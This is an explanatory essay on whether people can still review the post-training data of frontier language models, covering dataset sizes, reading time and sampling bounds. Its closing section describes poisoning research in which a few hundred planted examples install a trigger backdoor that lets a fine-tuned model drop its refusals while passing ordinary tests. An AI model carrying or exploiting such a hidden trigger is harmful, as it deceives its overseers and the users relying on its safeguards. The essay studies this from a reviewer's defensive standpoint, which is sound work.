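# Can the Post-Training Data of Frontier AI Models Still Be Reviewed?

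## Why would a reviewer start with post-training data?

AI developers use post-training data to turn a raw language model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens (a token is the unit of text that a model reads, about three quarters of an English word). Some developers then add an intermediate stage called "mid-training". Post-training is all the training that comes after these stages.

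Reviewing post-training data means examining what developers gave the model to imitate and what they rewarded, in order to judge whether the design suits its purpose. The reviewer might be a safety team inside the company, an outside auditor, a regulator, or a customer such as a bank. None of them can look up the rules by which a trained model works, because nobody wrote them down. They can test its behaviour, and researchers can trace some of its internal workings, but neither method shows why the developers designed it as they did. The training data holds at least some of those reasons, and post-training data has seemed the practical part to start with.

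### How InstructGPT learned to follow instructions

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a good case from which to learn the stages, because Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described each of its datasets and who made them. The team, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters in its largest version. GPT-3 continues text, which is different from doing what the text requests. When the researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT began the story. (The researchers picked that prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

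They got from one model to the other in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote the responses. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from the labelers and from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

Next, the labelers judged answers instead of writing them. For each of 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers that the model had produced. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each of which records which of two responses to one prompt the labeler judged better. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the whole set held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. On these the team trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a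 score $r(x,y)$. Training pushes down the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds on which response a labeler would prefer. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Here the team used 31,000 prompts, all from customers, with no human answers or rankings attached. The model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO changed the parameters accordingly. The quantity to maximise was

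$$r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$. The second term is a fine for drift: it grows as the new model comes to favour responses that the SFT model found unlikely, and $\beta$ sets the rate. The team added it to keep the model from over-exploiting the reward model's scores. In the main version they also mixed in some pretraining text, because RL had lowered the model's results on several public language tests.

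Even in 2022, the data file for the RL step contained only questions. During training, the model generated the answers it learned from, and a reward model with six billion parameters scored them. A reviewer of that step would have had to review the rankings used to train the reward model and the instructions for making those rankings.

### Design review in banks, and what it becomes for a learned model

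The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, divides the validation of a bank's models into three components. Conceptual soundness review examines how a model is built, covering its design, its construction and the tests that its developers ran. The design includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as customers and markets change. The agencies also want reviewers with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to do so honestly, and enough standing to get it changed.

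Reviewing a model's design is attractive because it can reveal some faults before they do any damage. For example, the developer of a model that estimates which borrowers will default may have assumed that the risk rises steadily with debt, or that ten years of loans in one region are a fair guide to next year's loans everywhere. A validator can dispute either assumption before any loan goes bad.

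A reviewer can find little to dispute in a language model itself, because no person set any of its billions of parameters. People chose its architecture, but GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same one, and Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference between them entirely to the human data. The assumptions about how an assistant ought to behave are in that data and in the instructions the labelers followed, so a reviewer looking for them would start there.

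InstructGPT's faults show how such a review might go. The model hedged too much, sometimes answering a simple question with a list of possible views. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few prompts with false premises. They thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what a user asked even when this might cause harm, and labelers had put helpfulness to the user first during training.

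A reviewer who had the labeling instructions could have predicted the last of these without running the model. Predicting the hedging would have taken more imagination. The problem behind the false premises was something missing from the data, which is much harder to spot than a bad example. The researchers also explained the hedging and the false premises only after seeing the behaviour, and they offered those explanations as suspicions.

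Applying this reasoning to language models is an inference that the bank regulators themselves have not made. They accept that a model's theory may be impractical to evaluate, but in that case they suggest interpretability measures (attempts to explain how a model reaches its outputs) or comparison with other models. A sceptic could fairly object that these suggestions direct reviewers away from reading the data. But the agencies list data selection as part of a model's design, and comparing a model with others reveals little about why it behaves as it does.

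The guidance does not bind anyone here either. The agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had set out model risk management. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeated the exclusion the same day in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

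Meanwhile, examiners have been relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, when they ask banks about AI, according to unnamed sources in CNA's June report *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers generative and agentic systems. The law firm Steptoe says in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements and directs attention to what a system may do, how much it does alone and how well people oversee it. Another firm, Mayer Brown, adds in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the OCC still applies the April principles only to models that are neither generative nor agentic. Conceptual soundness review is therefore an analogy for what follows. It makes clear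 what a design review is for, but it doesn't require one for a language model.

### The tractability argument

Why post-training data in particular, when pretraining data is also part of the design? The usual reasons fit together into what one might call the tractability argument. It has four premises:

1. The data is small.
2. Someone chose each part of it for a reason.
3. It strongly shapes how the model behaves.
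4. The reviewer can obtain it.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims different researchers made separately, mostly for purposes other than review. It needs each of its premises. If the data were not small, reviewers could not finish reading it, and if nobody had chosen it deliberately, they would have no reasons to assess behind the text. If the data had little influence, their findings would not matter much, and if outsiders could not get it, the developer would be left to review its own work.

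The best-known evidence that post-training data can be small comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for "less is more for alignment". The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference pairs and no RL. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, or some 560,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

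Zhou and colleagues showed that a developer could manage with very little data, but not that developers were doing so, and their introduction mentions instruction datasets with millions of examples. There is also some doubt about what their comparison measured. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific models did far better at their tasks. Yet when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers, using the same judging prompt as Zhou and colleagues, it preferred the LIMA-style model more often, although many of that model's answers were wrong.

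If judges reward a good manner to that extent, LIMA's 43% partly measures manner. That also limits what LIMA shows about small datasets. A thousand examples may well be enough to teach a model how an assistant talks, but a developer who also wants mathematics needs mathematics examples, and the total grows with each added skill. Even so, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still presents LIMA as evidence that a few good examples beat many poor ones.

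LIMA is a close to ideal example of deliberately chosen data. Zhou and colleagues took only top answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that had a score of at least 10, were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and were not written in the first person. A reviewer can argue with each of these rules. For instance, excluding the first person will have removed answers in which people reported their own experience.

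Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had asked dataset builders for this kind of care in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They were writing about the web text used in pretraining, and they wanted its collectors to choose what to include, rather than gather everything and then try to weed out the worst, as was common practice. They used the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which a project's datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. To avoid it, they recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget covers. They did not single out post-training data as the place where this would be feasible. LIMA is the sort of dataset their rule would produce, but nothing about post-training guarantees such a dataset, and a fine-tuning set can run up documentation debt as easily as a web crawl.

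InstructGPT only partly fits the premise that post-training data is chosen deliberately. Customers wrote most of its prompts for their own purposes. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information, but they did not choose the prompts one by one. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, and labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Any single preference pair might therefore reflect either OpenAI's policy or one labeler's taste. OpenAI did deliberately choose the rules for selecting prompts and the labeling instructions, so a reviewer would have learned more from those than from most of the individual examples.

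The best supported of the four premises is that post-training data has a strong influence. Labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing work, while the SFT step took 4.9 and the RL version 60, or about 0.13% and 1.6% of the pretraining amount. In LIMA, adding just 30 hand-written dialogues to the training set greatly improved the model's ability to hold a conversation over several turns.

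But post-training data doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages, which someone who had read all of that data might not have predicted. LIMA's training set included 13 carefully written responses to malicious or toxic requests, each a full or partial refusal. The model went on to respond safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The test was small, but a reviewer who read those 13 responses and found nothing wrong with them would have learned little about the four failures on malicious prompts.

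Zhou and colleagues drew a wider conclusion, which they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If true, this would explain why so little post-training data can change a model's conduct so much. It would also mean that almost everything the model knows, including any dangerous knowledge, comes from pretraining data that the reviewer has not opened. Ouyang and colleagues were more cautious, describing a model's final behaviour as a product of the underlying model and its data, the fine-tuning data, and the training method.

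Hardly anyone has argued for the remaining premise, that the reviewer can obtain the data. It holds for LIMA, whose dataset other researchers have since used to train their own models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the share of each type of request and some invented prompts in the style of real ones, which show what the data was about but are far too little for a review. Bank regulators expect access problems even with ordinary models. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still consider it sound practice to understand the data the vendor used in development.

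### Which kind of growth threatens which premise

Post-training has grown in several ways since LIMA, and they don't all affect the same part of the argument for starting with its data. Some models now use millions of examples, which challenges the claim that the data is small enough to read in full. A reviewer can read a sample instead, but if 30 dialogues can change how a model converses, a sample may easily miss the examples that matter most.

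Examples are less likely to have been chosen deliberately when a model writes the responses. A person may have picked the instruction that produced a hundred thousand responses without picking or reading any of them. There may still be a reason for the batch, but not necessarily for each example.

The growth of RL weakens both of those premises and changes what a reviewer would need to obtain. The dataset for InstructGPT's RL step already contained no answers. Where that step becomes a large part of training, people design the tasks and the graders (the programs or models that score each attempt), and the model learns from text that is generated only during training. Access also gets harder because developers have less reason to show outsiders their data as it becomes more commercially valuable.

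The influence of post-training data on a model is the only reason to start there that may become stronger as the data grows, because a longer and more varied post-training stage can change more of what a model does. That influence is also likely to be spread less evenly. If most of the new data teaches programming and mathematics, the examples that relate to honesty or refusal become a small share of a large set, and a reviewer has to find them before reading them.

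## How large has post-training data become?

A developer that publishes its post-training data today is likely to publish millions of examples. That is still very little compared with pretraining data. The figures in NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) imply roughly 70 billion tokens of SFT after 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, or about one token in 285. But 70 billion tokens is also about 94,000 times the length of LIMA's whole training set. The tractability argument requires post-training data to be small for the person who has to review it, whatever its size relative to pretraining data.

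### The sizes developers have disclosed

Developers that release the data itself provide the fullest disclosures. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases the data for its Olmo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes two SFT collections for the OLMo 2 models, of 939,104 and 866,138 prompts, both built on Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe. Ai2 then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without first building a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a model trained on a given text, counts between 367,000 and 378,000 prompts for the DPO stage, depending on model size.

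Olmo 3 followed at the end of 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) set out in *Olmo 3* to release every data point behind it, and their release lists 14 post-training datasets. There are so many because Olmo 3 has several versions. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and an experimental version goes straight from the base model to RL. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that borrows Olmo 3's recipe and lists mostly Instruct datasets, puts the recipe at 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

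Much larger preference collections exist. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million for training. They believed it was the largest curated collection of its kind at the time. Their figure shows how much preference data one team could assemble, but they were building reward models rather than an assistant, and a complete post-training run might use far less.

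Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model that learned to reason through RL, without earlier exposure to written-out reasoning, so its largest data counts are of problems for the model to attempt, while NVIDIA's are mostly of answers for the model to imitate.

| Model or dataset | SFT examples | Preference pairs | RL tasks | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 | 200,000 to 1.2 million | 31,000 | Ouyang and colleagues |
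| OLMo 2 (2025) | 866,138 or 939,104 | 367,000 to 378,000 (prompts) | – | *2 OLMo 2 Furious*; *OLMo-Detect* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | none | 40 million gathered, 26 million used | none | Liu and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 2.1 million | 150,000 | – | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | at least 9 million | – | – | NVIDIA |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | – | – | over 5 million STEM problems, 160,000 coding problems, 265,617 software tasks, over 130,000 tool-use tasks | Microsoft AI |

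A dash means the table has no count for that stage. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also went through RL, and Microsoft used SFT and human preference data.

The nine million figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is the sum of the SFT datasets whose sizes NVIDIA reports. They contain 3.7 million examples of mathematics, 3.5 million of competitive programming, 1.2 million of hardware design, 370,000 command-line sessions, 135,000 examples on safety, 100,000 of programming for graphics chips, and about 22,000 research tasks in which an agent searches for and reads documents. The sum leaves out science, chat, translated material and several other subjects, for which NVIDIA describes its methods but gives no quantities.

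Some post-training datasets are now far larger than InstructGPT's. Microsoft has more than 160 times as many RL problems in STEM subjects alone as OpenAI had RL prompts in total for InstructGPT. The trend in preference data is less consistent. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2 more than doubled its SFT data but apparently cut its preference data by more than half, and both preference sets are smaller than the upper estimate for InstructGPT's.

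Most of the new material teaches skills. Safety examples make up 1.5% of the Nemotron 3 Ultra sum, and 58.5% of Microsoft's STEM problems are mathematics. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a more mixed set for Olmo 3's SFT data, including 302,406 examples from a collection of chatbot conversations, 227,579 on using tools and 186,345 on Python algorithms. Another 69 examples, about one in every 30,000, are labelled "Hardcoded", which suggests that someone wanted very specific answers to them.

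The largest closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the number of SFT examples, preference pairs or RL tasks behind their current flagship models, though OpenAI published such counts for InstructGPT in 2022. Their datasets are probably at least as large as NVIDIA's or Microsoft's, since they compete on the same skills with at least comparable budgets, but this is a guess that outsiders cannot check.

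### Why the counts do not compare

The table doesn't show which developers have the most data, because an "example" has no standard size. An example can be a one-line question and reply or the complete record of an agent's work on a task, including every command and result. NVIDIA's second SFT stage includes examples of up to 512,000 tokens, and one of that length is two-thirds as long as LIMA's entire training set.

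Microsoft has published figures that show how much this matters. Its team trained three specialist models, for STEM and competitive coding, for agentic work, and for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by fine-tuning a single model on text that the specialists had produced. This is the mixture it used:

| Subject | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
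| Agentic work | 11% | 9% |
| General helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Dividing one column by the other shows that the average STEM or coding example was about 26 times as long as the average example on helpfulness and safety. (Because the 2% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 35.) For a reviewer who cares about the model's conduct, the relevant part of this dataset is about a third of the whole by number of examples, but about a fiftieth by length.

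Developers disagree about whether to plan the data mixture by tokens or by examples. When NVIDIA prepared SFT data for one of its specialist models, it set the proportions in tokens because response length varied widely between sources. Microsoft AI found it important to balance the mixture by number of examples, and reports that the resulting imbalance in tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. If that holds elsewhere, the number of examples is a better guide than the number of tokens to how strongly a kind of data affects a model's behaviour. But this is one team's experience with one recipe, and NVIDIA's model specialised in reasoning, which calls for long answers.

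Counts also depend on how many answers a developer collects for each question. For the same specialist model, NVIDIA kept 95,164 mathematics problems and generated several solutions to each, some with software tools and some by reasoning alone. After it removed the solutions that an AI judge marked wrong, 545,431 examples remained, nearly six per problem. A separate set of 5,751 problems that ask for a proof grew into 82,737 examples, because NVIDIA also generated checks of the proofs and checks of those checks. A reviewer would therefore have about 100,000 problems to check for suitability and more than 600,000 examples to check for sound reasoning.

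Translation multiplies examples as well. NVIDIA's 135,000 safety examples consist of 45,000 in English and about 15,000 machine translations of these into each of six other languages, so they cover at most 45,000 distinct situations. The translations could still contain new errors. NVIDIA translated each one back into English, dropped the 10–15% that differed too much from the original, and checked only the best- and worst-scoring translations by hand.

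The number of pairs in a preference dataset can be a misleading measure of its size, because one ranking can yield dozens of pairs. InstructGPT's pairs came from 33,000 prompts, and a dataset with 150,000 pairs may well cover more distinct questions than that. The OLMo 2 figure in the table counts prompts, so it is hard to compare with either dataset's pair count.

A model can also go through the same data many times. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think was trained with RL for 750 steps before its release. Ettinger and colleagues then continued the run to 2,300 steps on the same dataset and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Its score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to general requests, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Someone reviewing the RL data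 would open the same files for both models, even though they behave quite differently. The number of passes is a design choice that a reviewer has to find in the training settings.

A model may also train on only part of its dataset. In Microsoft's RL, the model first makes 16 attempts at a problem. The training software drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeed, because attempts that nearly all fail or nearly all succeed give the model little to learn from. Otherwise the model makes a full set of 128 attempts, and the problem is used for training only if between 10% and 80% of those succeed. Five million problems is therefore an upper limit on how many shaped the model. Which problems shaped it depended on how capable the model was when it attempted them, so nobody can identify them from the problems alone.

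The meaning of a count also depends on when the developer takes it. Microsoft's software tasks began as 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The team kept the 4.87 million that had been accepted by the project, changed fewer than 15 files, altered both the code and its tests, and were linked to a description of the problem. For each of these, an AI agent tried to build a working copy of the program for a model to practise in, and it succeeded for 2.08 million. Of these, 745,452 had tests that could distinguish a correct fix from a missing one, and 265,617 passed a final technical check. A further round of quality filtering and rewriting followed.

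Each task that passes the filters contains a whole code repository and its tests, so one task can hold more text than thousands of chat examples. A reviewer who wants to assess deliberate choices may learn more from the filters than from the tasks. For example, the rule that a request must change both code and tests skews the collection towards well-tested projects, and a reviewer can question that rule without reading any tasks.

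### Nemotron 3 Ultra in tokens

Measuring the data in tokens avoids some of these problems, since a long example counts for more than a short one. It also allows a comparison with pretraining data, which developers measure the same way. The token count for Nemotron 3 Ultra is easy to calculate because NVIDIA gives the number and length of the sequences in each stage of its main SFT.

These sequences are "packed". Conversations vary in length, while training hardware works best on blocks of equal length, so NVIDIA's software fits conversations together into blocks, much as one might fill boxes of a fixed size, and leaves very little empty space. Multiplying the number of blocks by their length therefore gives a close estimate of how much text the model went through. The first stage had 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens, and the second had 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens:

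$$204{,}800 \times 294{,}912 \approx 60.4\ \text{billion}$$

$$19{,}200 \times 515{,}000 \approx 9.9\ \text{billion}$$

Together they come to about 70.3 billion tokens. NVIDIA pretrained the model on 20 trillion, so the proportion is

$$\frac{70.3\ \text{billion}}{20\ \text{trillion}} \approx 0.35\%$$

These are tokens processed, so if the model saw some examples more than once, the dataset contains fewer distinct tokens and a reviewer would have less to read. The 20 trillion may also include repeats.

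The sum also leaves out much of the post-training. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models to guide the final one. The STEM teacher had its own SFT on 40 billion tokens, which would bring the total to 110 billion, or 0.55%. NVIDIA gives no comparable token figure for the other teachers. The sum excludes the text the model writes during RL, which could reach half a billion tokens in a single step. The 0.35% estimate therefore covers only the main SFT stages, and the share for post-training as a whole must be higher.

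NVIDIA's pretraining data also contains synthetic text in the format of fine-tuning examples, which NVIDIA calls "SFT-style" data. This text makes up 14.7% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 17.1% of the remaining 5 trillion. The total is about 3.1 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the amount in the SFT stages. Most of it is about STEM subjects and code, but NVIDIA also took multiple-choice questions about moral situations from SFT data it had released earlier, had another model add written-out reasoning, and added the result to the pretraining data.

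So the 0.35% figure covers only one stage, and material of the same kind makes up a much larger part of the training. Ettinger and colleagues likewise put instruction data and written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the data it had collected. A reviewer who opens only the files labelled "post-training" would see most of the deliberately written teaching material for Microsoft's model but only a small fraction of it for NVIDIA's.

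### Small relative to pretraining, large in absolute terms

Post-training data is still small relative to pretraining data, but it is no longer small in absolute terms. In 2022, InstructGPT's 13,000 SFT prompts were small by both standards.

The relative size of SFT has changed surprisingly little since then. InstructGPT's SFT step took about 0.13% as much computing work as pretraining. A given model does roughly the same work per token in both stages, so that figure is loosely comparable with Nemotron 3 Ultra's 0.35%. By this measure the share has not quite tripled in four years, whereas the number of SFT examples has grown nearly 700-fold. Pretraining grew at the same time and hid most of the increase. (Data is also only one measure of size. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ai2 spent on its 32-billion-parameter Think model.)

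Relative size matters to a developer deciding how much review it can afford. A company that has trained a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens can afford to run a much smaller model over another 70 billion tokens to look for faults. It can also afford to record where each example came from, if it starts early enough.

A human reviewer's workload depends on the absolute size of the SFT data, not on its share of the training data. If NVIDIA had pretrained its model on 40 trillion tokens, the SFT share would have halved, but a reviewer would still have had about 53 billion words to read. Bender and colleagues' rule about documentation budgets also concerns absolute size.

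Post-training data is therefore small only in relative terms, which is the sense that helps a human reader least. A defender of the tractability argument could answer that a reviewer need not consider all of it, since some of the sets that developers use are still tiny. For the last part of its competitive coding teacher's training, NVIDIA removed every problem that the model could already solve in all eight of eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 still raised the score on a standard coding test by 2.4 points. Olmo 3's 69 "Hardcoded" examples would fill a few pages. These sets are easy to find because the developers named them or counted them separately, but an equally influential group of examples within NVIDIA's 3.7 million on mathematics would have no such label.

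## How much can people read, and what does a sample show?

One person would need about 2,000 years of full-time work to read Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT data once. The reading speed behind that estimate comes from Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, who combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The average for adults reading English non-fiction silently was 238 words a minute, and most adults fell between 175 and 300. A working year of 1,800 hours has 108,000 minutes, so someone who did nothing else would get through

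$$238 \times 108{,}000 \approx 25.7\ \text{million words a year}$$

The 70.3 billion tokens come to about 52.7 billion words, which makes 2,050 years. The same rate gives these times for other datasets:

| Data | Words | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA, whole training set | 560,000 | 39 hours |
| InstructGPT, prompts for all three steps | 12.7 million | 6 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, main SFT stages | 52.7 billion | 2,050 years |
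| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining | 15 trillion | 580,000 years |

The InstructGPT row counts only the prompts, using the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report, which are 408 tokens for SFT, 199 for the rankings and 166 for RL. The answers that labelers wrote for SFT were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The labelers also ranked somewhere between 133,000 and 299,000 answers from the model. If those averaged 100 tokens each, reading them would add five to ten months, and two people could still read everything within a year.

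Reading faster doesn't help much. At the speeds most adults read, the SFT data would take between 1,600 and 2,800 years to read. Brysbaert cites earlier research showing that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed, reading the data would take nearly 490 years.

The true figure is probably well above 2,000. The rate of 238 words a minute comes from people reading ordinary prose, but most of NVIDIA's SFT examples are mathematics or code. A reviewer may need several minutes for a few dozen words of these, to check whether each line of a proof follows from the one before or to work out what a program does. Reviewing prose is also slower than reading it if the reviewer has to compare each answer with a policy.

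A large company could conceivably hire 2,000 people for a year to read all the data, but each would see only a two-thousandth of it. A fault that is obvious across a hundred examples can look like one odd answer to a reader who sees it only once. For most reviewers, the practical choice is to read a sample.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples are bad in some way that a reader would recognise, and the reader draws $n$ examples at random. Each has a probability of $1-p$ of being good, so the chance that all of them are good is $(1-p)^n$. (This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the set.) The more bad examples there are, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

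$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

and since $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, an approximation that works for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations after a run of patients without a death.

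A post-training set of 10 million examples would be roughly the size of the Nemotron SFT sets that NVIDIA has counted. If a reviewer read 1,000 examples at random and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of bad examples would be 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the set could still contain about 30,000 bad examples. Reading that sample would take about ten weeks if the examples were as long as NVIDIA's.

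Now suppose that the set contains 250 bad examples and the reviewer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rate is 250 in 10 million, or 0.0025%, and turning the rule round gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.000025} = 120{,}000$$

That is 1.2% of the set, and would take one person about 25 years to read. A sample of 1,000 would have roughly a 2.5% chance of including at least one of the 250.

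These figures hold only if the reader recognises every bad example. A reader who notices only half of them needs a sample twice as large. Recognising them can be hard, because some examples look faulty by design. NVIDIA's SFT data includes reasoning that NVIDIA cut off at random points to teach the model to work within a limit. Its chat data includes conversations in which the assistant's earlier replies are deliberately poor, but the model trains only on the last reply. A reader who didn't know this would report both as errors, and might then start to ignore real errors that look similar.

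The reviewer also has to draw the random sample or trust whoever draws it. A thousand examples chosen by the developer give no statistical bound on what the rest of the data contains.

One objection to relying on the rule applies even when the draw is fair. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that people estimating the rate of something they have not yet observed should use what they already know about it, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when they are used in later decisions. The 30,000 in the first example is the largest plausible number after a clean sample, and a developer who treated it as a best guess might discard a good dataset. A lower estimate would be reasonable if the examples came from a source that had proved reliable before.

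This works for ordinary mistakes, where past experience is a fair guide. It helps much less against someone who plants bad examples on purpose, because that person would naturally put them in a source that reviewers already trust.

### When a few hundred examples matter

In most datasets, a few hundred scattered mistakes among 10 million examples probably make little difference. A wrong date in one answer and a faulty sum in another don't push the model in the same direction, and thousands of correct answers counteract them. A small group of examples that all teach the same thing can have a larger effect, particularly if nothing else in the data contradicts them.

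A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how small such a group can be. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grow.

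The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

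At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to post-training. Souly and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta that was already post-trained, and fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the number of bad examples and, separately, the amount of clean data, from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data, so someone who tested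 it without knowing the trigger would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

This makes sampling less practical as datasets grow, because the reviewer has to read proportionally more while the attacker's work hardly increases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 bad examples, a reviewer has to read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. For InstructGPT's 13,000 SFT examples, that would have been about 155 examples, or an afternoon's work. For a dataset of 10 million, it is the 120,000 calculated above.

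Even reading everything might not be enough. If 2,000 readers divided 10 million examples among themselves at random, only about 14 of them would see more than one of the 250, and the rest would have no repetition to notice. Software that searches the whole set for unusual repeated phrases would have a better chance of finding them.

How far the result carries over to frontier models is uncertain. Anthropic describes the behaviours in the pretraining experiments as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The fine-tuning experiment tested a harmful behaviour, but used at most 100,000 clean examples, a hundredth of the 10 million assumed here. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean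 text slowly weakened the backdoor.

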